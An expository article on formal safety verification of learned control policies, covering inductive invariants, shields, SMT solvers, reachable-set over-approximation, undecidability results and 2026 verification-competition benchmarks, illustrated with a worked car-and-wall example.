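# Safety verification of learned control policies with inductive invariants and shields

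## Systems, policies and the question of safety

Safety verification of learned control policies is a branch of formal methods, the field that uses mathematical proof to establish what hardware and software can and cannot do. It deals with controllers that a computer has learned from experience and that control a physical system, such as a car, a drone, the cooling of a data centre or a pole that has to stay upright. The user specifies the states in which the system may start and the states it must never reach. The problem is to determine whether any run from a permitted start can reach a forbidden state, however long the run lasts.

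Safety verification of learned control policies relies mainly on two constructions, inductive invariants and shields. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every permitted starting state and no forbidden state, and that the controlled system never leaves. Finding one proves that the system is safe for unlimited time. A shield runs alongside the learned controller and either lets its action through or substitutes a safe one.

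The need for such methods has grown as learning has spread in robotics. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe that the complexity which makes learned robot controllers useful also makes it hard to be confident in them. Such controllers are difficult to interpret, and they often do badly in situations unlike their training.

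### States, actions and the closed loop

A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, in enough detail that the future depends on nothing earlier. An action is something the controller can do at that moment. The transition rule takes a state and an action and gives the next state. Manganaris and colleagues use a general form in which the rule is a set of triples (s, a, s′), each recording that action a can lead from state s to state s′. Several triples may share the same s and a, so the rule can include a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that the controller does not choose and that affects the next state within known bounds.

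A policy is a rule that maps the current state to an action, and a neural policy uses a neural network to compute that action. The environment and the policy running together form the closed loop. Because the policy determines the action from the state, each state of the closed loop determines the next, apart from any disturbance. A trajectory is the sequence of states s0, s1, s2, … that the closed loop passes through, starting from s0. Safety is a property of the closed loop as a whole, so a policy that is safe in a light vehicle may be dangerous in a heavy one.

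The standard illustration is an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller has to keep balanced on its lower end. In Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, the state of the pendulum is its angle and its angular velocity, and the action is a single real number. A differential equation f gives the rate at which the state changes. Since a digital controller acts only at fixed intervals of length t, they approximate one transition under a policy π by

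s′ = s + f(s, π(s)) · t

with t equal to 0.01 seconds in their experiments. The states fill a continuous plane, so no computer can list them.

A smaller system, with whole numbers only, makes it possible to follow every step by hand. A car drives towards a wall. Its state is the pair (x, v), where x is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed in metres per step. The action a is −1 (brake), 0 (hold the speed) or +1 (accelerate). The transition rule is

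v′ = max(0, v + a)

x′ = x − v′

so the speed changes first and the car then moves by its new speed. The maximum with 0 keeps the car from reversing. The initial set, written S0, contains every state with x at least 20 and v from 0 to 6. The unsafe set, written Su, contains every state with x below 0, which means that the car has gone into the wall. There is no disturbance. The original policy, the one whose safety is in doubt, is

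a = +1 if x ≥ 10, and a = −1 if x < 10.

From a standing start at 20 metres, the closed loop passes through (20, 0), (19, 1), (17, 2), (14, 3), (10, 4) and (5, 5). At exactly 10 metres the condition x ≥ 10 still holds, so the car speeds up once more before it begins to brake. The policy bases its action only on distance, a weakness that anyone can see in a one-line rule. No reader will spot a weakness by inspecting a pendulum network from the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, which has two hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons and about 49,000 weights if fully connected.

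### Why a good average reward is not enough

Nobody sets those weights by hand. Reinforcement learning finds them by trial and error. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, an agent acts, the environment returns a reward and an observation of the current state, and over many episodes the agent arrives at a policy that usually maximises the expected reward. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write the objective out. A run with rewards r0, r1, r2, … has the return

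R = r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later rewards count. Training adjusts the weights so as to raise the expectation of R. Safety comes in, if at all, as a negative reward for reaching an unsafe state.

Expected reward is an average, so it can hide a crash that happens from only a few starting states. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely starting states. A fast policy gets a reward of 10 from 999 of them but crashes from the last, with a penalty of 100, so its mean reward is 9.89. A cautious policy never crashes and gets 9 from every state, so it ranks lower by expected reward. Raising the crash penalty to 2,000 lowers the fast policy's mean to 7.99 and reverses the order. But training estimates the mean from sampled runs, and a thousand runs from random starting states have a 37 per cent chance of missing the one that leads to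 the crash. If they miss it, the penalty has no effect on the estimate, however large it is.

The sampled runs are also finite, as Zhu and colleagues stress, while the user wants safety without a time limit. A five-step test of the car from (20, 0) ends at (5, 5), with the wall still five metres away. Although the car then brakes, its next two states are (1, 4) and (−2, 3), so it hits the wall. From a standing start at 1,000 metres, even forty steps of steady acceleration cover only 820 metres and look harmless. The decision that causes a crash can come long before the crash. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car that has to slow down long before it reaches a cliff, when no sensor could yet detect anything abnormal.

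Trained policies fail in practice. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues defined 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. On the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps each, and the neural policy entered the unsafe set in 41 of them. The network had been trained with a limit of 90 degrees but tested with a limit of 30, so this figure shows what happens when the requirement changes after training, which is fairly common. In another test, with an angle limit of 23 degrees, they counted 60 unsafe runs in 1,000. Of the fifteen networks in their main experiments, seven had no failures in 1,000 runs of fifty seconds. These seven results are encouraging, but they cannot rule out failures from initial states that were not sampled or failures after fifty seconds.

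### Three tasks

The first task is to check whether any trajectory from the initial set reaches the unsafe set under the original policy. One such trajectory is enough to show that the policy is unsafe, and the car's run from (20, 0) is an example. Deliberately searching for an unsafe trajectory is called falsification. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish it from verification, because a search that finds no unsafe trajectory does not guarantee that none exists.

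A policy that passes the check still needs a certificate, an argument that covers every start and every length of run, and producing one is the second task. An inductive invariant can provide this argument, whereas simulation cannot do so even for the car, which has infinitely many starts because x has no upper limit. The search for an invariant may fail even when the policy is safe, as Zhu and colleagues say explicitly, because any practical search covers only invariants of some chosen form. Still, a careful user has little choice but to treat the policy as unsafe until somebody finds either a proof or a crash.

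If the check finds a crash or fails to produce a certificate, the third task is to supply another policy. Retraining the network produces another network that must also be verified. The alternative is a backup policy simple enough to prove safe. For one version of the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues found a backup policy with just two coefficients. It multiplies the angle by −12.05 and the angular velocity by −5.87 and adds the results. They reasonably conjecture that a program of this kind is easier to prove safe than the network it imitates. Such a policy usually performs worse than the network, so the network stays in control and a shield switches to the backup policy only when the network's action may be unsafe.

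### What an SMT solver does

All three tasks lead to questions about whether any numbers satisfy a given set of conditions. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that answers such questions. The 2008 paper *Z3*, which introduced a widely used solver from Microsoft Research, defines the problem as deciding logical formulas with respect to background theories such as arithmetic. According to the documentation page *SMT Solving*, Z3 gives one of three answers. "Sat" means suitable values exist, "unsat" means none exist, and "unknown" means Z3 could not decide, for instance because it ran out of time.

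A solver can check whether the car can hit the wall in its first step. The formula requires that x ≥ 20, that v lies between 0 and 6, that (x′, v′) follows from (x, v) under the original policy, and that x′ < 0. The solver returns "unsat", which means that no state satisfies these conditions. At 20 metres or more the car accelerates to a speed of at most 7, so it ends the step at least 13 metres from the wall. This single result covers infinitely many starting states. A solver can therefore prove a statement about all states by showing that it has no counterexample. If the condition on the start is dropped, and the formula requires only a state with x ≥ 0 whose successor has x′ < 0, the solver returns "sat" with an example, perhaps x = 1 and v = 4. This result alone does not show that the car can reach that state from a permitted start.

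According to the survey chapter *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, most solvers combine a SAT solver, which handles only true and false, with specialised solvers for each theory. In the example from the first step, the SAT solver would try the case x ≥ 10, and the arithmetic solver would find that its inequalities contradict one another. The other case, x < 10, contradicts x ≥ 20. Since both cases lead to a contradiction, the answer is "unsat".

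A formula may also leave a whole condition for the solver to find. De Moura and Bjørner's *Applications and Challenges in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* gives the example of a program that starts with x = 0 and y = 0 and adds 1 to x and 2 to y as long as x is below n. The goal is to show that y = 2n at the end. The unknown condition must hold at the beginning, remain true after each pass through the loop, and imply y = 2n when the loop stops. A solution is "2x = y and x ≤ n".

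### Origins

That unknown condition is a loop invariant. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1949 that programmers attach separately checkable assertions to a routine. Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) proved such assertions by induction on the number of commands executed, and Tony Hoare's rule for loops followed in 1969. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) applied similar reasoning to systems that obey differential equations. A barrier certificate is a function of the state whose zero level separates the unsafe set from every trajectory that begins in the initial set. Shields came from chip design, where Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed them in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) to enforce a few critical properties on hardware too complex to verify.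 Alshiekh and colleagues then placed a shield around a reinforcement learner, using a finite abstraction of its environment. Meanwhile, *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) used barrier certificates to decide when an unverified controller should hand over to a provably safe one. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues combined these lines of work for neural policies with continuous states and actions. More recent work has made shields easier to apply. In the grid worlds of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single function call generates the model from which the software computes a shield before training begins.

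## Initial and unsafe states as the user defines them

Given the user's initial set S0 and unsafe set Su, a policy is safe if

for every start in S0, every admissible sequence of disturbances and every time t = 0, 1, 2, …, the state at time t lies outside Su.

A disturbance is admissible if it stays within the bounds the user sets. In one benchmark from Zhu and colleagues, a car has to stay in its lane and the disturbance is the curvature of the road. A proof then covers every road that stays within the curvature bound, including one with the worst possible curvature within that bound at every step.

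### The pendulum's sets as inequalities

A solver can use the sets only if they take the form of formulas. For the pendulum, with angle η and angular velocity ω, Zhu and colleagues write

S0: −20 ≤ η ≤ 20 and −20 ≤ ω ≤ 20

Su: not (−90 < η < 90 and −90 < ω < 90)

with both quantities in degrees (for ω, presumably degrees per second). The initial set is a square in the plane of angles and velocities, and the unsafe set is everything outside a larger square. Because the "not" applies to the whole bracket, a state is unsafe as soon as either number reaches its limit. A pendulum that stands exactly upright but turns at 95 degrees per second is therefore unsafe.

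For a setting such as a Segway, where large swings are unacceptable, Zhu and colleagues replace 90 with 30 in both places. In a separate case study they count any angle beyond 23 degrees as unsafe. These changes make the problem much harder. In the worst initial state in S0, the pendulum leans 20 degrees and turns outwards at 20 degrees per second. With the limit at 90 degrees, a steady net deceleration of about 3 degrees per second squared stops it in time. If the initial set stays the same, the required deceleration rises to 20 with the limit at 30 degrees and to about 67 with the limit at 23. Changing the unsafe set also requires a new shield.

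### What the property leaves out

A proof for the car covers only starts at least 20 metres from the wall, so it gives no guarantee for a start at 12 metres, even if the car would be safe there. Simulation can supply weaker evidence about such starts. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) reports 1,000 simulated runs from each of several enlarged initial sets, which give 99.9 per cent confidence that a further run would avoid the obstacles and reach its target. This confidence applies to a randomly chosen start, while a proof also holds for the worst start in the initial set.

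If S0 is empty, every policy satisfies the property, because there is no initial state from which it could fail. A misplaced sign can make S0 empty, as in 20 ≤ η ≤ −20, which no angle satisfies. A solver that searches for a crash will then return "unsat", just as it would for a safe policy. The user can catch the mistake by first using the solver to check that S0 contains at least one state.

If S0 and Su overlap, a run that starts in the overlap is unsafe at time 0, so no policy can satisfy the property. This would happen if a user tightened the pendulum's limit to 15 degrees but left the initial set at 20. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) excludes this case by defining S0 and Su as disjoint.

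Safety also does not require the system to perform its task. Suppose the car's policy is always to brake. From a standing start the car never moves, and even from (20, 6) it stops at (5, 0). This policy is safe from every start in S0 but useless for driving. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore pairs the "avoid" property with a "reach" property, which requires every trajectory to enter a goal set by some final time step T. A car that never moves fails this requirement unless it starts in the goal set.

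### States from which no action helps

Consider the car at x = 9 with v = 6, before it has hit the wall. With the brakes fully on, the next states are (4, 5), (0, 4) and (−3, 3), and any other choice of actions brings the car to the wall at least as fast. The state (9, 6) is unrecoverable, which means that it is outside the unsafe set Su but no choice of actions can keep the car out of Su.

The unrecoverable states follow from the unsafe set, the transition rule and the available actions; the user does not choose them. For example, if the brakes could reduce the speed by 3 at each step, the car at (9, 6) would stop six metres from the wall. Position alone does not determine whether a state is recoverable. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed.

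This shows exactly where the original policy goes wrong on its run from (20, 0). At (10, 4), the car could still brake and stop four metres from the wall. Instead, it accelerates to (5, 5), where it needs ten metres to stop but has only five.

The original policy crashes from both (10, 4) and (9, 6), but a better policy can avoid the crash only from (10, 4). This difference matters for shields, and *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) defines it for stochastic systems. A state is in a policy's safe set if that policy's probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there is below a threshold ε. It is in the maximal safe set if the best available policy can bring that probability below ε. So (10, 4) is in the maximal safe set but not in the original policy's safe set, while (9, 6) is in neither.

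An initial set should contain no unrecoverable states, which is a stricter condition than having no overlap with Su. The car needs 15 metres to stop from (20, 6) and 21 metres from (20, 7). If the user raised the highest initial speed from 6 to 7, the initial set would still not overlap Su, but no policy could be safe. For small systems, algorithms can compute all recoverable states and detect such a mistake before training.

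### Rules about the order of events

Whether a state belongs to Su cannot depend on how the system reached it, so Su cannot express some ordinary requirements. Suppose the car must halt somewhere between 12 and 10 metres from the wall before it goes any closer. A car at (8, 1) obeys this rule only if it has already halted in that range, but its state is the same whether or not it did, so no set of pairs (x, v) can distinguish the two cases.

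The solution is to add the missing fact to the state as a variable m, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the car halts in the required zone. The state is now (x, v, m). The unsafe set still contains every state with x < 0, and it now expresses the rule about order by also containing every state with x < 10 and m = 0.

Goodall and Belardinelli turn what they call regular safety properties into sets of unsafe states. They define a safety property as a rule for which every violating run begins with a bad prefix, a finite sequence of steps after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. The property is regular if a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can recognise the bad prefixes. At each step the automaton reads which of the relevant facts hold and updates its internal state q. The pair (s, q) of system state and automaton state then serves as the new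 state. A pair is unsafe if the automaton has recognised a bad prefix, so obeying the rule means avoiding the unsafe pairs.

One test uses the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. The first rule allows the submarine to surface only with a diver on board and forbids it to run out of oxygen or be hit. The diver condition applies only after the submarine has left the surface, presumably because the game starts there. This rule needs an automaton with five states. Another rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and its automaton needs 31 states to count the steps. Adding this kind of memory multiplies the number of states, because each environment state is paired with each automaton state. A grid world with 225 cells and a 22-state automaton has 4,950 pairs.

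The 30-step deadline makes the surfacing rule a safety property, because there is a definite step at which the rule is broken. A rule that the submarine must surface eventually is not a safety property, because a submarine that has stayed down for a million steps may still come up. A user can therefore encode a task with a deadline in the unsafe set, but not an open-ended task, however much memory is added to the state. Akinwande and colleagues let the unsafe set change from step to step, which is convenient for an obstacle that moves on a known schedule. Adding a clock to the state has the same effect with a single fixed set.

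Goodall and Belardinelli require the rule to hold with probability at least 1 − ε rather than with certainty. In their experiments on small environments, this threshold lies between 0.95 and 0.99. In several of their grid worlds, each move has a small chance of going in a random direction, so certainty may be impossible for any policy that does something useful.

### Limits on acceleration and jerk

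Passengers can be hurt without any collision. Cano and colleagues study limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. They work with a finite set of positions and compute the rates as differences. With a time step of 1, the speed is the latest position minus the one before, the acceleration is the latest speed minus the one before, and so on. Written out, the jerk at time t is

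s(t) − 3·s(t−1) + 3·s(t−2) − s(t−3)

where s(t) is the position at time t. On its run from (20, 0), the car passes through the distances 14, 10, 5 and 1. The jerk is 1 − 15 + 30 − 14 = 2, because the car goes straight from full acceleration to full braking. A limit of 1 would forbid this, although none of the four distances is unsafe in itself.

A property of order k uses differences up to the k-th, so speed has order 1 and jerk has order 3. Cano and colleagues prove that, over a finite set of states, the properties of order k are exactly the conditions on k + 1 consecutive states. If the state includes its own recent history, such a condition is again an ordinary unsafe set. A shield needs to store only the last k states, because the proposed next state is the (k + 1)-th. Cano and colleagues also prove that a shorter history is not enough for some properties.

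The number of possible histories grows quickly with k, so Cano and colleagues also propose a method that works upwards through the orders. It discards every history with an unsafe speed before it considers acceleration, and so on. On a grid of about 540 by 120 positions, it discarded about 90 per cent of the candidates at each level and finished in 24 seconds, while their other two methods exceeded the 60-second time limit. On another problem of the same size, with different limits, the lower orders excluded nothing and all three methods ran out of time.

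Limits on rates also make more states unrecoverable. If the car has just accelerated and is at (9, 4), braking at once stops it three metres from the wall. With a jerk limit of 1, it must first hold its speed for one step, so it passes through (5, 4), (2, 3) and (0, 2) and hits the wall at (−1, 1). The car can avoid the collision only by breaking the jerk limit. Most people would choose the jolt, but if the unsafe set includes both, the jolt violates the safety property just as the collision does.

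### Who answers for a wrong specification

If Su omits a real danger, a proof that the policy avoids Su is still correct, but it does not rule out that danger. One benchmark from Zhu and colleagues models glucose control in diabetic patients, and its safety property requires only that plasma glucose stay above a threshold. A controller that let glucose rise without limit would satisfy it. This omission is acceptable in a test of a synthesis method but would be a serious error in a medical device.

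Specialists make such errors too. Cano and colleagues give an example formula that combines limits on position, speed and acceleration. Calculating acceleration takes three positions, so under their definition the formula takes effect only at the third time step. It does not require a safe position at the first two steps, so a car could start inside a wall and still satisfy it, as they point out in an appendix. Their layered version fixes this by enforcing each limit as soon as there are enough positions to check it.

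In *RECREG*, one rule requires an agent that enters a cell marked B to stay there for one more step. The printed formula requires only that if the agent is outside B now and in B at the next step, then it is in B at the next step, which no run can violate. The automaton reported for this rule has four states, more than an unbreakable rule would need, so the experiments probably used the intended version. Still, a verifier given the printed formula would approve any policy. A simple precaution is to write down a few runs that should break the rule and check that they do.

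Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, can reduce how much people have to get right. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) applies one to a neural network that sets drug doses. The main theorem concerns the drug's concentration in the patient. The network verifier Marabou proved a narrower property of the network alone, and the proof assistant Rocq checked that this property was sufficient for the theorem. This check would have exposed a mistake in the narrower property. People still had to judge whether the theorem described what matters for the patient and whether the equations for the drug were right.

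*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) assigns the choice of unsafe states to the legal or regulatory authority, which can then trust the system as long as it starts inside the verified set. This is sensible where the authority understands the harm better than the developer. But a regulator is more likely to prohibit dangerous swings than to specify limits of 30 degrees and 30 degrees per second. The developer will often choose those numbers, and the developer also benefits if the proof succeeds. The authority should therefore review the inequalities that define both sets, and the developer should have to justify every number in them.

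## Checking whether trajectories can reach an unsafe state

The reachable set of a closed loop contains every state that some trajectory from the initial set visits. A policy is safe exactly when its reachable set has no state in common with Su. The computation starts with R(0) = S0 and repeats one step:

R(k+1) = all states that can follow a state in R(k)

where the policy chooses the action and the disturbance may take any value within its bounds. R(k) then contains every possible state at time k, and the reachable set is the union of R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on. After each step the verifier tests whether R(k) overlaps Su.

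For the car, this example uses only the seven starts at exactly 20 metres, with speeds from 0 to 6. The original policy accelerates in all of them, so R(1) consists of (19, 1), (18, 2) and so on up to (13, 7). R(2) runs from (17, 2) to (5, 8). The check fails at the third step because R(3) contains the unsafe state (−2, 7). Tracing this state back leads to the start (20, 6).

When the car starts more slowly, it takes longer to crash. From (20, 4) it passes through (15, 5), (9, 6), (4, 5), (0, 4) and (−3, 3). At (15, 5) it could still brake and stop five metres from the wall, but it accelerates into the unrecoverable state (9, 6) and crashes three steps later. Anyone can confirm that this trajectory is a true counterexample by applying the transition rule five times, without relying on the verifier that found it.

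### Boxes and false alarms

Listing the states works for a few whole-number starting states, but not for the pendulum, because the closed loop bends its square initial set into an irregular shape. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), computing the next set exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear dynamics with a neural policy. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one. If the over-approximation avoids Su, the true set does too. The simplest choice is a box, which has a lower and an upper bound for each state variable.

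The extra states can cause false alarms. Suppose that the car always brakes and has only two possible starts, (10, 4) and (16, 6). Both are safe, since the car stops four metres from the wall in one case and one metre from it in the other. The smallest box that holds both starts has distances from 10 to 16 and speeds from 4 to 6. It also contains (10, 6), from which the car passes through (5, 5) and (1, 4) and hits the wall at (−2, 3). A verifier that works with boxes has to allow for this start:

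| Step | Distances from the two real starts | Distances in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 16 | 10 to 16 |
| 1 | 7 and 11 | 5 to 13 |
| 2 | 5 and 7 | 1 to 11 |
| 3 | 4 and 4 | −2 to 10 |

The faster of the two real starting states is also farther away. The box doesn't preserve this connection, so it also includes a state with the shortest distance and the highest speed. Each step then starts from every state in the previous box, including states that no trajectory visits, so the error accumulates. The difference between the two real distances shrinks by two metres at every step, while the box's range of distances grows by two metres.

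One remedy is to split the initial set and check each part separately. In this example, each part is a single point, and the false alarm disappears. Splitting requires much more computation as the number of variables grows. For example, cutting each of twelve variables into ten intervals gives a trillion boxes.

Another remedy is a shape that can lean. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g1, …, gq, called generators, and it contains every point

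c + β1·g1 + … + βq·gq

with each β between −1 and 1. For the braking car, the centre (13, 5) and the single generator (3, 1) describe the line segment from (10, 4) to (16, 6). As long as the speed is at least 1, braking turns (x, v) into (x − v + 1, v − 1). Over three steps the centre moves to (9, 4), (6, 3) and (4, 2), while the generator becomes (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Every point of the segment is then exactly four metres from the wall, and there is no alarm. A rule of this linear kind always turns a zonotope into another zonotope without error. A neural policy is not linear, so it needs further approximation.

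### Bounds through a ReLU network

In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, and then outputs max(0, z). If every input has a lower and an upper bound, z is largest when each input with a positive weight is at its upper bound and each input with a negative weight is at its lower bound, and smallest when these are swapped. Applying max(0, z) then raises any negative bound to 0. Repeating this layer by layer gives bounds on the action, and the transition rule turns these into bounds on the next state.

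A small network shows how the bounds become loose. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them. The true output is the absolute value of x, which lies between 0 and 1. Each neuron's value also lies between 0 and 1, so the layer-by-layer bounds put the output between 0 and 2. The upper bound is too high because it adds the two neurons' maximum values, although the neurons are never both positive for the same input.

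It helps to keep each bound as a linear function of the input. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then max(0, z) never rises above the straight line

u·(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, the lines for the two neurons are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They sum to 1 for every x, so the upper bound on the output is now exact. Akinwande and colleagues describe linear bounds of this kind as the basis of the best current network verifiers. Only neurons whose z can take either sign introduce error. If the bounds are still too wide, a verifier can split such a neuron into the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0, and the neuron is linear in each case. Splitting n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Computing the exact output set is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

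*Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) represents the output of each ReLU layer as a union of polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. It repeats the computation over a finite time and checks whether the resulting sets overlap the unsafe region. Later tools mostly use looser sets to run faster.

A verifier that reduces R(k) to a box before every step also discards information about how each state depends on earlier ones. Akinwande and colleagues' CLIPPER algorithm avoids this by joining copies of the policy and the dynamics for all T steps into a single graph. It encloses the nonlinear parts of the dynamics between linear bounds and expresses the bounds on each later state in terms of the initial state and the disturbances. If the bounds on the states are too loose, it splits a neuron or the range of a state variable.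 Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools.

### Safe, unsafe and unknown

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Safe" means that no computed set overlaps Su, so no trajectory reaches an unsafe state within the steps covered. "Unsafe" means that the verifier has found a trajectory from the initial set into Su. "Unknown" means that a computed set overlaps Su but the verifier has found no such trajectory. For the braking car's box, the verifier returns "unknown", although both real starts are safe.

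When a differential equation governs the system, a simulated run that reaches an unsafe state may not prove the system unsafe, because simulation introduces numerical errors. CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, begins with random simulations. If one of them violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with reachability analysis (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The violation is certain if the whole set computed around the run lies in the unsafe region at some moment.

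An "unknown" result can mean that a crash is possible or only that the bounds are too loose. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, simulated 1,000 runs of a small car and saw no unsafe behaviour, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. They could not tell whether the flagged regions contained rare crashes that the simulations had missed or only states added by the over-approximation. They changed the policy in 39 small regions of the state space, and the repaired policy passed the check.

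The answer also depends on the tool and how much computing it does. One benchmark is a double pendulum, two linked rods that the policy has to keep within given angles and velocities for one second. CORA returned "unknown" after about six seconds. CROWN-Reach, a tool from the University of Illinois, proved the same policy safe in 67 seconds after splitting the initial set into 225 boxes. The open-source tool JuliaReach used 72 boxes and took almost 14 minutes. After an "unknown", it is therefore worth trying a finer split or another tool before giving up on the policy.

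### From a fixed number of steps to unlimited time

A finite computation proves safety for unlimited time if a computed set lies inside an earlier one. After four steps of braking, the segment for the two starts runs from (2, 2) to (4, 0). The box around it has distances from 2 to 4 and speeds from 0 to 2. One step later, the fifth set has distances from 1 to 4 and speeds from 0 to 1. The sixth set has the same distances and speed 0, so it lies inside the fifth. Every state in the fifth set moves to a state in the sixth, so the car can never leave the fifth set once it is there. Together, the sets computed so far form an inductive invariant.

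Kresse and colleagues define certified safety without a time limit by this test. In their cruise-control experiments, where a car must not run into a slower one ahead, every repaired policy passed within 200 control steps. Their policies assign one fixed action to each cell of a grid, so there is no need to bound a network's output over a cell. With a conventional neural policy, errors may make the computed set grow even while the true set shrinks, in which case the policy never passes the test. Zhu and colleagues found the leading network verifiers of 2019 ineffective over unlimited time when the dynamics were complex.

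No algorithm can decide in every case whether a trajectory reaches an unsafe state. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this for ReLU policies in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, even when the next state is just the network's output. Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line if the counter is zero. The machine is fully described at any moment by three numbers, which are the current line number and the values of the two counters.

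Schilling and Zimmermann construct a network with six hidden layers that takes a two-counter machine's current line number and two counter values and computes the next three values. The closed loop then runs the machine, one instruction per step, and the machine stops exactly when the loop reaches a state with the line number of the stop instruction. No algorithm can determine for every two-counter machine whether it stops, so no algorithm can determine for every such closed loop whether it reaches a given set, even from a single initial state. The undecidability comes from applying the network an unlimited number of times. For a single pass through a ReLU network, the question is decidable, although NP-complete.

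Verification can still succeed on particular systems despite the theorem, as it does for the braking car. It is also easier to show that a system can reach an unsafe state than to show that it can't. For a class of environments that includes those that switch between several linear rules, Schilling and Zimmermann show that a search will eventually find an unsafe state if the closed loop can reach one, but may run forever if it can't. For nonlinear dynamics, the problem is undecidable with any kind of controller, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

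### What current tools can verify

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. In 2026, four tools took part in its category for neural network control systems. The category had 12 benchmarks, and all the tools ran on the same hardware. Developers choose their own tools' settings, so the running times reflect expert use. The results below are selected from the report by Sasaki and colleagues. Some specifications also require the system to reach a goal, so "verified" can mean more than safe.

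| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s, 50 steps | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum (less robust policy) | 4 | 1 s, 20 steps | unknown, 5.6 s | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s, 50 steps | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown, 9.5 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s, 20 steps | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | violated, 1.9 s |
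| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s, 40 steps | unknown, 95 s | no result | unknown, 7.5 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s, 500 steps | verified for a smaller initial set, 227 s | unknown, 6.5 s | no result |

The number of state variables alone does not determine how hard a system is to verify. The quadrotor has twelve, yet CORA verified it in about half a minute. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes and almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the initial range of each of the six uncertain variables to a hundredth of its original width.

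In the Docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed below a limit that becomes stricter as it gets closer. Nobody in the competition has verified it, although it has only four state variables and linear dynamics. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear form of the speed limit. The small margin probably contributes too. At the nearest and fastest initial state, the speed is about 0.396 metres per second and the limit is about 0.403, so a small error in the bounds is enough to cause a false alarm. In CORA's analysis, the simulations looked stable but the computed set grew uncontrollably. Kresse and colleagues certified three of their grid-based policies on a version of this task after local repairs, but the competition's neural policy remains unverified.

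The cart-pole policy, which balances a pole on a moving cart, acts every 0.02 seconds, so analysing ten seconds of motion requires 500 passes through the network, and each pass can add error. CORA's developers verified the policy only after reducing the initial range of each variable to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

The fourth tool, immrax from the Georgia Institute of Technology, verified the cruise-control benchmark in 0.12 seconds. It models the policy as adjusting its action continuously, whereas the benchmarks specify updates at fixed intervals. This difference changes the result for a single pendulum, where the other three tools verified the policy with an update every 0.05 seconds but immrax found a violation under continuous updates. Both results can be correct because they concern different closed loops, so the user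 has to know which one matches the hardware.

The 2025 competition used the same benchmarks, and the set of solved instances barely changed in 2026. JuliaReach became faster after its developers reworked the underlying software libraries, and its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. The policies in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and no horizon is longer than 40 seconds. These tools are useful for small controllers and short manoeuvres, but they are far from being able to verify a large robot policy for a day of operation.

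### Training policies that are easier to verify

The computed sets grow more slowly if small differences in the state cause only small differences in the action. A developer who can still change the training can also train the policy for this property, as Wendl and colleagues do with set-based reinforcement learning.

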